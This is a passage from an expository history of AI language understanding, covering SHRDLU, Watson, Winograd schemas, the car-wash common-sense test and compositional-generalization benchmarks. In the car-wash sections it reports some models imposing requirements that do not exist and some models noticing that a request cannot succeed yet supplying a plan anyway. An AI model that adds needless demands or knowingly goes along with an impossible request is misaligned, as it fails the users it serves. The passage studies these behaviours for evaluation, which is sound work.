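Adding knowledge to SHRDLU would also have become harder as the program grew. Any piece of knowledge could call on any other, so a programmer who changed one had to consider its effects on the rest. A program with 100 pieces has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 1,000 has 499,500. In his lectures, Winograd described this difficulty as a general drawback of storing knowledge as programs.

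He also described a failure that a bigger database would not have fixed. In "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke," "it" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, and the bottle if the speaker has just asked for furniture polish. People work out what the speaker is trying to do. SHRDLU used rules of thumb to choose what "it" referred to, such as preferring whatever the last sentence was about. Winograd said that his rules captured only the tiniest part of the knowledge involved.

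### The Lighthill report

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and it published his report the following year. He divided the field into practical automation, computer-based study of the brain and mind, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted mostly of building robots. He thought the first two had achieved something, though less than their champions had promised, and that the bridge had failed.

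SHRDLU was one of the few projects Lighthill praised. He thought it showed that people rely on knowledge even for the fine details of language. But he thought extending SHRDLU to larger subjects was impractical because of what he called the combinatorial explosion. When a program has several options at each step, the number of sequences it may have to check multiplies with each step, so methods that work on a toy problem can take impossibly long on a real one. His report helped persuade the British government to end support for AI research at most universities.

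Lighthill was right about programs that search through hand-entered knowledge. Nobody built a SHRDLU for everyday life, and Winograd himself had stopped working on it within about a year of the report. But the argument doesn't apply to every way of processing language, and Lighthill could not have assessed methods that acquire their knowledge from text.

Winograd's later views went further than Lighthill's. According to *A More General Critique of AI*, he came to reject the assumption that thinking consists of manipulating representations of a world that exists independently of the observer. He argued that thinking is an interaction with the world, and that this interaction affects how we perceive things. SHRDLU's difficulties are weak support for such a broad conclusion, because the effort of writing knowledge by hand is enough to explain why the program didn't grow.

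### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In one of his 1974 lectures at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tokyo, Winograd compared ordinary programs, which run fast but are hard to extend, with statements in formal logic. A programmer can add logical statements one at a time without worrying much about the others. But systems that reasoned from them were so slow that they usually handled fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten.

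In 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and aimed to build much faster machines for logic. The ministry wanted computers that could hold conversations, translate between languages, interpret pictures and reason like people.

The project's method was logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and leaves the computer to find a proof. Suppose the facts are that a nostril is part of a nose and a nose is part of a person. One rule links them:

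X is part of Z if X is part of Y and Y is part of Z.

When asked whether a nostril is part of a person, the computer looks for a Y that satisfies both conditions and finds the nose. If an attempt fails, it backs up and tries another, much as SHRDLU did when looking for a red block. Grammar rules can take the same form. For example, a string of words is a sentence if it consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The same mechanism could therefore analyse a question and reason about the answer. A machine with many processors could also explore several possible proofs at once.

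Faster machines did little to overcome the combinatorial explosion. If ten rules might apply at each step, a proof of six steps can require a million attempts (10⁶). A machine a thousand times as fast can make a billion attempts in the same time, which is enough for nine steps (10⁹), only three more. Knowing which of the ten rules was relevant would have helped much more, but Winograd had pointed out that the logic systems of 1974 had nothing that corresponded to this human judgement. Somebody also had to write the rules for everyday knowledge, as in SHRDLU.

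### The 1984 panel on an "AI winter"

American researchers were worried about what would happen if the Fifth Generation failed. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel whose transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He described a worst case for the next five years in which the Fifth Generation would get nowhere, Japan's government would give up on computing, and a large American military programme would collapse. Every start-up would fail, big companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI. He thought even a milder version of this was unlikely. He said some people called this condition the "AI Winter". The panel made the term known, though McDermott was evidently repeating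 a phrase he had heard elsewhere.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier and suggested how it might happen. Large firms were setting up AI groups and staffing many of them with people who had only read a book on the subject. When the groups disappointed them, the firms' presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, and research funding would shrink even if the research was sound. Schank admitted that he had done some overpromising too. Ten years earlier, when a colleague warned him that his goals were too hard, he had replied that he could reach them in ten years, but he now thought fifty might not be enough.

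Ron Ohlander, who represented the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, saw a healthy interest in AI within government and expected the funding to continue. Three years later, new management at DARPA cut the funding severely. The market for computers built to run AI's main programming language collapsed that same year, as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. The Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992 without producing machines that could converse or translate as planned. Many researchers renamed their work, and "machine learning" was one of the new names.

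McDermott's worst case was therefore a better forecast than Ohlander's reassurance, although the events took longer than five years. Failures with language explain only part of what happened, because the workstations would have ruined the makers of specialised computers even if the software had worked perfectly.

### How Watson answered a clue

IBM's Watson took its knowledge from text that people had already written, which avoided much of the labour that had limited SHRDLU. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They were the show's two most successful human champions. The clues are statements, often with puns or misdirection, and contestants have to work out who or what they describe.

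Watson needed several stages to get from a clue to an answer. For one clue in the contest's "U.S. Cities" category, contestants had to name a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle.

1. Programs analysed the grammar of the clue and worked out what kind of thing it was asking for, here a city.
2. Watson searched its documents for the important words and collected possible answers, such as Chicago and Toronto.
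3. For each candidate, more than a hundred scoring programs assessed the evidence. One might check whether the candidate was the right kind of thing, and another how closely a passage matched the clue.
4. A formula combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each candidate was to be right, and Watson ranked the candidates by it. IBM had set the weights in the formula using thousands of past clues.
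5. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the top candidate was high enough.

This clue came in the final round, in which everyone must answer. Watson said Toronto, but the right answer was Chicago. IBM's engineers explained that category titles on the show are often loose or jokey, so Watson had learned to give them little weight. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Toronto scores 0.9 for matching text and 0 for being an American city, while Chicago scores 0.5 and 1. If matching text has a weight of 4 and the category a weight of 1, Toronto wins by 3.6 to 3. If the category had a weight of 3, Chicago would win by 5 to 3.6.

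A later analysis by the information systems researcher Daniel O'Leary found that Watson had the right answer to 75.4% of all the contest's clues, and to 94.1% of those for which its confidence level was high enough for it to answer.

IBM then sold Watson as a tool for advising doctors, especially in cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on such a tool and shelved it in 2016 without using it to treat patients. In 2022 IBM sold the main assets of its Watson Health division.

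Watson had plenty of medical text to search, but medicine lacked other features that had made *Jeopardy!* manageable. The show provided thousands of old clues, each with one short, accepted answer. Oncologists can disagree about the best treatment for a patient with several illnesses, it may take years to learn who was right, and the answer may not appear in any document. A system that gives no answer when its confidence is low also leaves doctors without help on difficult cases. These differences probably explain much of Watson's failure in medicine.

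### Forty-one years of clues on one computer

Language models have since made it easy to repeat the quiz on a far larger scale. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, ran 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues from 1984 to 2025 through Qwen2.5-14B, a free model that fits in a nine-gigabyte file. The model had to answer every clue. A program counted an answer as correct if its wording matched the official answer exactly or closely, so it sometimes rejected correct answers that were worded differently. The run took 4.6 hours on one graphics processor.

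The model got 67.0% right, against Watson's 75.4%. The comparison is rough, since Watson's figure comes from a two-game match with at most 122 clues, and chance could move it by about eight points either way. Even so, a model not built for quizzes came fairly close to a system that IBM had designed for this quiz and run on ninety servers.

Qwen2.5 may have seen many of the old clues during training, because they are available online. To check for this, Noever and McKee looked separately at 8,950 clues from 2025 onwards, after the model's training had ended. The model got 65.0% of these right, so remembering the clues cannot explain much of its success. But most of the facts behind the new clues were old. A new clue about ancient Rome tests whether the model can recognise familiar knowledge in new wording, and doesn't require it to know about anything that happened after 2024.

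Noever and McKee write that Watson would score zero on clues from after it was built. They did not test this, and the 2011 contest is evidence against it, since IBM had not seen those clues when it built Watson. Watson's documents were fixed, as are Qwen2.5's parameters, but either system can answer a new clue about an old fact.

Noever and McKee also gave 300 older clues and 300 recent ones to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, which got 96% and 95% right. This comparison is a weaker test of contamination because they chose the recent clues based on when Qwen2.5's training ended, and Opus 4.8 is a newer model that may have trained on some of them.

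### Understanding the clue and juggling the letters

Much of IBM's engineering on Watson went into interpreting clues. Noever and McKee conclude that general models now do this routinely, and that wordplay remains hard because the answer depends on letters and sounds. Their model correctly answered 88% of science clues and 87% of clues about places, but only 58% of wordplay clues.

They support the claim about understanding mainly with the show's dollar values, which rise with difficulty. The model answered 71% of easy clues correctly, 66% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, a small decline. They take the values to reflect mostly how convoluted the phrasing is, but a clue may also be worth more because the fact is obscure. Accuracy also fell to 48% on final-round clues, which tend to be the most indirect. A more direct test would rewrite each clue as a plain question and measure how much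 the score improves. Still, 67% would be hard to reach without understanding most of the clues, and Qwen2.5 has none of Watson's separate programs for analysing them.

The evidence on wordplay comes from small models. Noever and McKee tested five of them on 1,384 clues, chosen to balance the types and levels of difficulty, with a more lenient check of the answers:

| Model | All clues (%) | Science (%) | Wordplay (%) |
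|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-14B | 58.2 | 75 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.7 | 78 | 38 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 67.9 | 82 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.5 | 87 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.9 | 93 | 55 |

Of these columns, every model scores lowest on wordplay. The largest Qwen model scores 17 points higher on it than the smallest, about the same gain as in science. With perhaps 170 clues of each type, a single score could be off by about seven points either way, but a 17-point gain is unlikely to be chance. Larger models in this family seem to get better at wordplay, but it still lags behind their general knowledge.

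Letters are awkward for language models because they usually receive text in chunks of several characters, so a model must have learned how a chunk is spelled to rearrange its letters. A reasoning model can write the letters out one by one, but Qwen2.5-14B typically answered in under a second, which left little time for that. The high score of Opus 4.8 doesn't show whether the strongest models can solve wordplay clues, since Noever and McKee don't break it down by type. It scored 96%, missing 12 of the 300 older clues. If 30 of those clues were wordplay and all 12 mistakes were among them, it would have solved only 60% of the wordplay.

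### The work of changing the subject

Winograd, the Fifth Generation's planners and IBM all expected their methods to extend well beyond the first application, so a developer's confidence is poor evidence that a method is general. The amount of work people must do before a system can handle a new subject is better evidence.

SHRDLU's grammar could be reused for another subject, but someone had to write the new words and a new model of the world. IBM could keep Watson's overall design when it turned to medicine, but it still needed suitable documents, ways to score medical evidence, and enough cases with reliable answers to set the weights. Noever and McKee needed only an instruction and the clues, and the same Qwen2.5 file can summarise or translate a letter if the instruction changes. This supports the general-method version of the claim, even though Watson may have been the better *Jeopardy!*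 player. The success of a general-purpose model in the 2025 translation contest also supports it.

The same comparison applies to products built on language models today. If a product needs a year of special data collection and tuning for each new hospital or law firm, it has some of Watson's problem, however capable its underlying model is.

A weakness in a general system can also affect its performance in more than one subject. A model that has trouble with letters will probably struggle with anagrams on a quiz show, rhymes in a translated poem, and the vowel-free sentences in the Last Translation Benchmark.

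## Knowledge of the world that a text leaves unstated

SHRDLU could settle an ambiguous phrase because it had a complete list of the objects on its table. Ordinary writing comes with no such list, and writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know, so a program has to get that knowledge from somewhere else. Ten years before SHRDLU, Bar-Hillel objected to machine translation because, he argued, no program could get that knowledge.

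### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, built his argument on a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen," the story goes on, and John is very happy. Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same, for these reasons:

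1. Readers choose the enclosure because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
2. The surrounding text doesn't supply this knowledge. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation, suggested looking at more and more words on either side of the ambiguous one. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, who already know about sizes. A computer could have the whole book in memory and still not know.
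3. Nobody can give a computer the knowledge either, because that would take a "universal encyclopedia". In a sense people know infinitely many facts. If you know that a room contains exactly eight chairs, you also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. You work these facts out when you need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do so.

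The first premise is still true, and so is the second if "text" means a single book, but the third failed. Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to enter the facts, or at least design the scheme for inferring them. Little John's story leaves out the size of a toy box, but that size affects millions of other sentences, in which people put crayons into boxes, boxes into cupboards and toddlers into playpens. A language model predicts those sentences better if its numbers somehow reflect which things fit inside which, so training tends to adjust them that way. Weaver's wider context was a better idea than Bar-Hillel allowed, provided that it includes a good part of everything people have written.

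Asking a current system to translate Bar-Hillel's sentence would prove little, because textbooks have discussed it for decades. The *Jeopardy!* experiment is better evidence, because a nine-gigabyte file that answers two thirds of half a million quiz clues is a fair approximation of the encyclopedia Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical".

His remark about the chairs has held up better. A model can store a fact without using it where a sentence requires it, and models tested on the Last Translation Benchmark often used the relevant facts only after reading the contributors' rules.

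Bar-Hillel conceded that a whole scientific article might contain no sentence like his example. But he argued that if such sentences occur at all, anyone who promises the quality of a human translator must employ an editor. He also warned against being impressed by partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations. A program that settles all but four of the words, and leaves three candidates for each of those, cuts the number to 81 (3⁴). He expected the remaining work to take many times the effort already spent, even though the job looks nearly finished, and he thought a few per cent could never be done.

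Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. The results of the 2025 translation contest refute this prediction, but not his argument for using an editor.

### Trophies and suitcases

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test for the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Terry Winograd. The best-known item is a minimal pair:

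- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The program has to decide what "it" refers to. "It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, because a thing fits only into something larger than itself.

The twin sentence keeps a program from succeeding by simple counting. Suppose a program looks up how often each noun occurs near each adjective. To use invented numbers, it finds "big" near "suitcase" 900 times and near "trophy" 300 times, and "small" near "suitcase" 600 times and near "trophy" 200 times. It picks the suitcase both times and gets one of the two right, no better than tossing a coin. A program that always picks the first noun does equally badly.

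A program can solve a Winograd schema by counting which words appear together if each adjective usually describes a different one of the two nouns. For example, "The nurses threw away the bandages because they were tired" is a bad schema when paired with the same sentence ending in "torn". Nurses get tired and bandages get torn, so a program can work out what "they" refers to in both sentences without knowing why people throw things away. Schema writers had to avoid such pairs, which made good schemas slow to write.

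Language models capture richer statistics than counts of neighbouring words. One method replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and picks the sentence to which the model assigns the higher probability, either the one in which the trophy is too big or the one in which the suitcase is. By 2019 several transformers had passed 90% accuracy after training on large amounts of general text and then on sentences of the same kind as the test.

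Much of that extra training material came from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had paid members of the public to write. The researchers filtered out problems that a simpler program could solve from associations between words. One transformer trained on WinoGrande got about 90% of Levesque's schemas right but only about 79% of WinoGrande's own test problems. The 11-point difference suggests that some of the original schemas were easier than they looked, although crowd-written problems may also be harder because of flaws such as unclear wording. People got 94% of WinoGrande's test problems right, and larger models later closed the gap with them there too.

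Working out what doesn't fit in a suitcase has little practical use for a machine. Winograd schemas were meant to test common sense, on the assumption that a program could do well only by having some. The results of 2019 undermined that assumption, because tens of thousands of practice problems gave the systems another possible way to succeed. The systems may have learned about sizes or about the habits of people who write schemas, and the score would be the same either way. Still, the sceptics who had predicted that learning from text would get nowhere with such sentences were wrong.

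### Pronouns outside the test

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025), a McGill University thesis, examines how meaningful scores on such tests are. It studies coreference, which occurs when two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up before he went to school".

Systems that can handle Winograd schemas, the hard cases, don't necessarily handle the easier pronouns in ordinary text. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, by Porada and his supervisor, compares language models with programs built specially for coreference. The language models did well on the schemas but relatively poorly on some everyday pronouns. Combining a language model with a specialised program produced higher scores, which suggests that the two were good at different things.

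Test designers also define coreference differently, for example in how they treat general terms like "dogs" in "dogs bark when they are bored". A system that leads on one test can trail on another.

Porada also checked whether a model's judgements of plausibility are consistent. If it is plausible that a kid likes marmalade, it should also be plausible that a person likes a food, since the second statement only replaces the words with more general ones. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, gave inconsistent scores as the words became more general. A model can therefore judge a specific statement correctly without having the general knowledge that would make its judgement dependable.

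These results come from older systems. The newest language model in the thesis is Llama 3.1, from 2024, and reasoning models have since come into wide use. In 2025, many newer models got a much simpler question wrong.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

On 15 February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that his post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. Some commenters connected it with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how a program can tell which of countless unstated facts matter to a decision.

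Four days after the post, Wunderlich published a larger trial, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that sells access to language models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Of the 53, 42 chose "walk", and the usual reason given was that the distance was short and walking saves fuel. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never.

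Correct answers sometimes came with poor reasoning. Two versions of Perplexity's Sonar initially chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. On the repeat runs, one of them made the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

The five models that always passed were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. They can hardly have trained on a question that was four days old, so contamination doesn't explain their success. But the list fits poorly with the general-method version of the claim, which implies that newer and larger models do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

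### Changing the errand

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, first looked at how seven freely available models arrive at an answer. They didn't let the models write anything. They read off the probability that each model gave to either word and calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one in favour of walking (e^2.2 ≈ 9). On six differently worded versions of the question, six of the seven models gave walking the higher probability every time, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. A score of 13.8 means odds of roughly a million to one.

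They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. Distance matters for getting coffee, but for washing a car the score should favour driving at every distance. Instead, the two curves fell together, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The errand made some difference, but the answer still depended mainly on distance. Qwen3-32B, for example, first preferred to drive to the coffee shop at 5 kilometres and to the car wash at 2. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that chose to drive, had a similarly shaped curve.

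The main experiment covers 100 everyday decisions, each in two versions. In one version, an unstated requirement determines the right answer, as the need to bring the car does at the car wash. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement and reverses the answer. An earlier, looser set of pairs included a trip to the car wash to pick up a gift card, for which walking is fine. In the newer set, the two versions in each pair differ in length by at most two words. Five people rated each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to both versions.

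The second version is needed because a model could pass the first by always choosing the more demanding option, such as driving. Li and colleagues therefore measure selectivity, which is how often a model picks the demanding option when the requirement applies, minus how often it picks that option when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always answers "drive" gets every question of the first type right but has a selectivity of zero. The models answered each question seven times in July 2026. "Presence" in the last column refers to the 16 scenarios that resemble the car wash, where something has to be at the destination.

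| | Right when the requirement applies (%) | Right when it doesn't (%) | Selectivity | Right on presence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 88.3 | 0.88 | 96 |
| Human raters | 96.5 | 90.2 | 0.87 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 0.84 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 83.3 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 0.82 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 80.8 | 0.80 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 0.71 | 69 |
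| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 75.1 | 0.65 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 76.3 | 0.64 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 0.61 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 60.6 | 0.41 | 28 |

The best model did as well as the human raters, even though the raters' answers determined which pairs stayed in the test, which favours the raters. Most models rarely missed a requirement outside the presence scenarios. In the presence scenarios they were right 73% of the time on average, and when the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, only 46% of answers were "drive". The opposite mistake was spread more evenly, with models choosing the demanding option about a fifth to a quarter of the time in every kind of scenario when nothing required it. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it imposed one that didn't exist in 18% of its answers.

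Pairs also give some protection against contamination. A model that has only learned "drive" as the answer to car-wash riddles will also give it for the gift card, so its loss in the second column will cancel its gain in the first.

The paper's results depend heavily on the scoring. An earlier version reported that no model exceeded 75% when it had to answer a question correctly ten times out of ten. That total mixed questions that had a hidden requirement with questions that didn't, so the revised paper warns readers not to use it as a measure of whether models notice requirements. Among the questions with a hidden requirement, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84.5% correctly all ten times.

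### Thinking before answering

Prompting models to reason first did little to help them use knowledge they may already have. Li and colleagues asked four models to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions first, or to break the goal into steps. Among the twelve combinations of model and prompt, the only statistically significant gain was a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it broke down the goal. "Think step by step" changed selectivity by about 0.01 at most in either direction. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 choose the demanding option more often when it was unnecessary.

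With the list of conditions, which the earlier version of the paper had presented as a partial fix, Llama 4 Scout's overall accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. But the whole gain came from questions where no requirement applied. On questions where one did, its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%.

This experiment compares ways of asking. It doesn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, because each model ran on its maker's default settings and some reason by default. There is only weaker evidence for that comparison. Chris Hay, a scientist interviewed in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, said that failing models are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, reports that every GPT model failed with thinking off and that all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on.

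One try in a chat window is weak evidence, since GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of ten tries in Wunderlich's test. Four of the supposedly different GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word, which led chorrocks to suspect that a single shared system had produced all four. Still, the pattern fits the results of Li and colleagues, who tested seven models without letting them write out their reasoning and found that six chose walking. Reasoning probably helps a good deal on this question, but nobody has shown with paired questions how much it helps in general.

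A fix that works in isolation may also fail in a real product. Jo raised one model's success on the car wash question from 30% to 85% with a template borrowed from job interviews, in which the model describes the situation and the task before it recommends an action. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with such a template. When the same template was part of a longer prompt of the sort companies use, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with another.

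### Seeing the problem and carrying on

A model can also mention the missing requirement and then ignore it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot succeed and padded them with numbers that could prompt a calculation. In one type, the user wants to fill up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. In others, the user plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or pay with a photograph of banknotes. The right response is to point out the problem instead of supplying a plan.

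Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues first put each request to a strong model and kept those it got wrong, rewording the easier ones until the trap was well hidden, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. This process probably explains why Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the presence scenarios but only 44.5% here.

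GLM-5.1 reportedly went along with the request 86% of the time even after recognising the trap. That calculation leaves out answers in which the model spotted the trap straight away and refused. If we divide the number of answers in which the model recognised the trap but complied by that number plus all successful refusals, the rate is about 62% for GLM-5.1 and about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. The behaviour and the difference between the models are both real, but the published percentage overstates how often the behaviour occurs.

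Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant common sense and that the wording of the request suppresses it. They took cases in which four models had gone along with a request and asked the models about the underlying fact on its own, and more than 90% of the responses were correct. But they tested only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so the correct responses are unsurprising. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no sign of having noticed a problem in 31% of its answers, and the experiment didn't test whether it had the relevant knowledge in those cases.

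Both models that were instructed to check first whether the task is feasible did better. But every request in the collection is impossible, so the instruction could also have made the models more likely to object to reasonable requests. Li and colleagues found this kind of harm when they tested prompts on pairs.

None of these experiments includes the models of autumn 2026, and a few months can change the results. In July, the gap between the best and worst of ten models then in use was already larger than the gap between the best model and a person.

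### Is the question unfair?

Many people who saw the car wash question blamed the person asking, and one, quoted by IBM, called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question leaves out where the car is. Claude Opus 4.5 advised Wunderlich to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. He lists this among the funnier mistakes, but it makes sense if the car is already there. The answer isn't obvious to all people either. When a polling company asked 10,000 of them for Wunderlich, 71.5% said "drive", though some of the others may have pressed a button without thinking. The models could ask what the user means, but Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, pointed out that people would go crazy if models always did.

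This defence is weak because someone whose car was already at the car wash would have no reason to ask about driving there, unless he had a second car. It also doesn't match the reasons in the models' answers, which were mostly about fuel and convenience. *The Carwash Test*, a project that put a similar question to dozens of chatbot settings between March and May 2026, adds that many products act on a model's first response, so the user gets no chance to clear up a misunderstanding.

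Danilevsky also said the question no longer works, because it has been all over the internet and "it's been learned". Tests of GPT models by chorrocks suggest otherwise, at least with thinking off. If Danilevsky is right about other models, their success on this question is no longer useful evidence, and the less famous scenarios are better tests.

Those scenarios also provide a direct check on whether the wording causes the errors. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the requirement, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose by 16 points more than when they added an equally long clause about something else. The weaker models therefore fail because the requirement is left unstated. The human raters also answered without that clause, and they agreed on the answers with high confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same wording, answered all 16 presence scenarios correctly every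 time.

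## New combinations of familiar words

The sentence "the postman bit the dog" states who did the biting, but knowledge of dogs and postmen would suggest the wrong answer. To understand it, a reader has to combine familiar words in an unfamiliar way, an ability called compositional generalization. Critics were already arguing that neural networks lack this ability almost thirty years before the transformer was introduced.

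### The argument of 1988

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), when neural networks were coming back into fashion as models of the mind. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand others. No English speaker understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". A tourist with a phrase book is different, because he can learn to ask for the station and be unable to say anything else.
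2. A mind that builds its thoughts out of parts would explain this. If it has a slot for the lover and a slot for the loved, and can put John or Mary in either, then it can form both thoughts.
3. A neural network need not have such slots. Somebody could build one that responds correctly to "John loves Mary" and not to "Mary loves John". If a particular network handles both, that is a result of its training and does not follow from its being a network.
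4. Neural networks therefore don't explain why people always have both abilities. A network with the slots built in would explain it, but then the slots do the explaining and the network is only the hardware.

Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that networks guarantee the ability but left open that a network could acquire it, so their conclusion is weaker than the one sceptics often draw from it. A firm that uses a language model has no reason to care whether the model's ability to handle "Mary loves John" was guaranteed or learned, as long as it is reliable. But if the ability depends on training, we should expect gaps wherever the model had little relevant training, and researchers can look for those.

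The first premise is also slightly oversimplified. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira found in 2003 that people sometimes reverse the roles in passive sentences such as "the dog was bitten by the man", apparently because they rely on what usually happens.

### Jump, and jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the prediction in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their test, SCAN, consists of 20,910 simple commands, each with one correct sequence of actions:

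| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

They used recurrent networks, the type that transformers later replaced, and trained them only on these commands. When they picked the training commands at random and tested on the rest, the best network got more than 99% right. They then removed every longer command containing "jump" from the training set, which still included "jump" by itself, as well as "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice". On the commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best result was just over 1%.

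Most benchmarks split their items at random, as in the first test, so nearly every test item closely resembles items in the training set. SCAN showed that a network can score almost perfectly on such a split and still be almost unable to use a new verb. The test was harsh, though, because these networks had no other language to draw on, whereas a person who learns an invented verb and immediately understands "do it twice" already knows how verbs work.

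Five years later Lake and Baroni published a sequel in *Nature*, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They gave 25 people an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. After studying 14 examples, people got about 81% of new combinations right. Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on a long series of similar languages and changed what the words meant each time, so the network could succeed only by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them. It got about 82% right and made some of the same kinds of mistake as people. A network trained in a similar way got less than 1% of SCAN's "jump" commands wrong, but it failed every command whose correct output was longer than any it had seen in training.

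The sequel shows that neural networks can combine words systematically. It doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network learned to do this through training designed to teach it. For the same reason, it gives little support to the general-method version of the claim.

### Oliver's kiwis

School word problems are convenient for testing large language models on new combinations, because a program can put new names and numbers into an old problem and calculate the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000.

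They also made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces it to $18.

The most famous change adds an irrelevant clause to a word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

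The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
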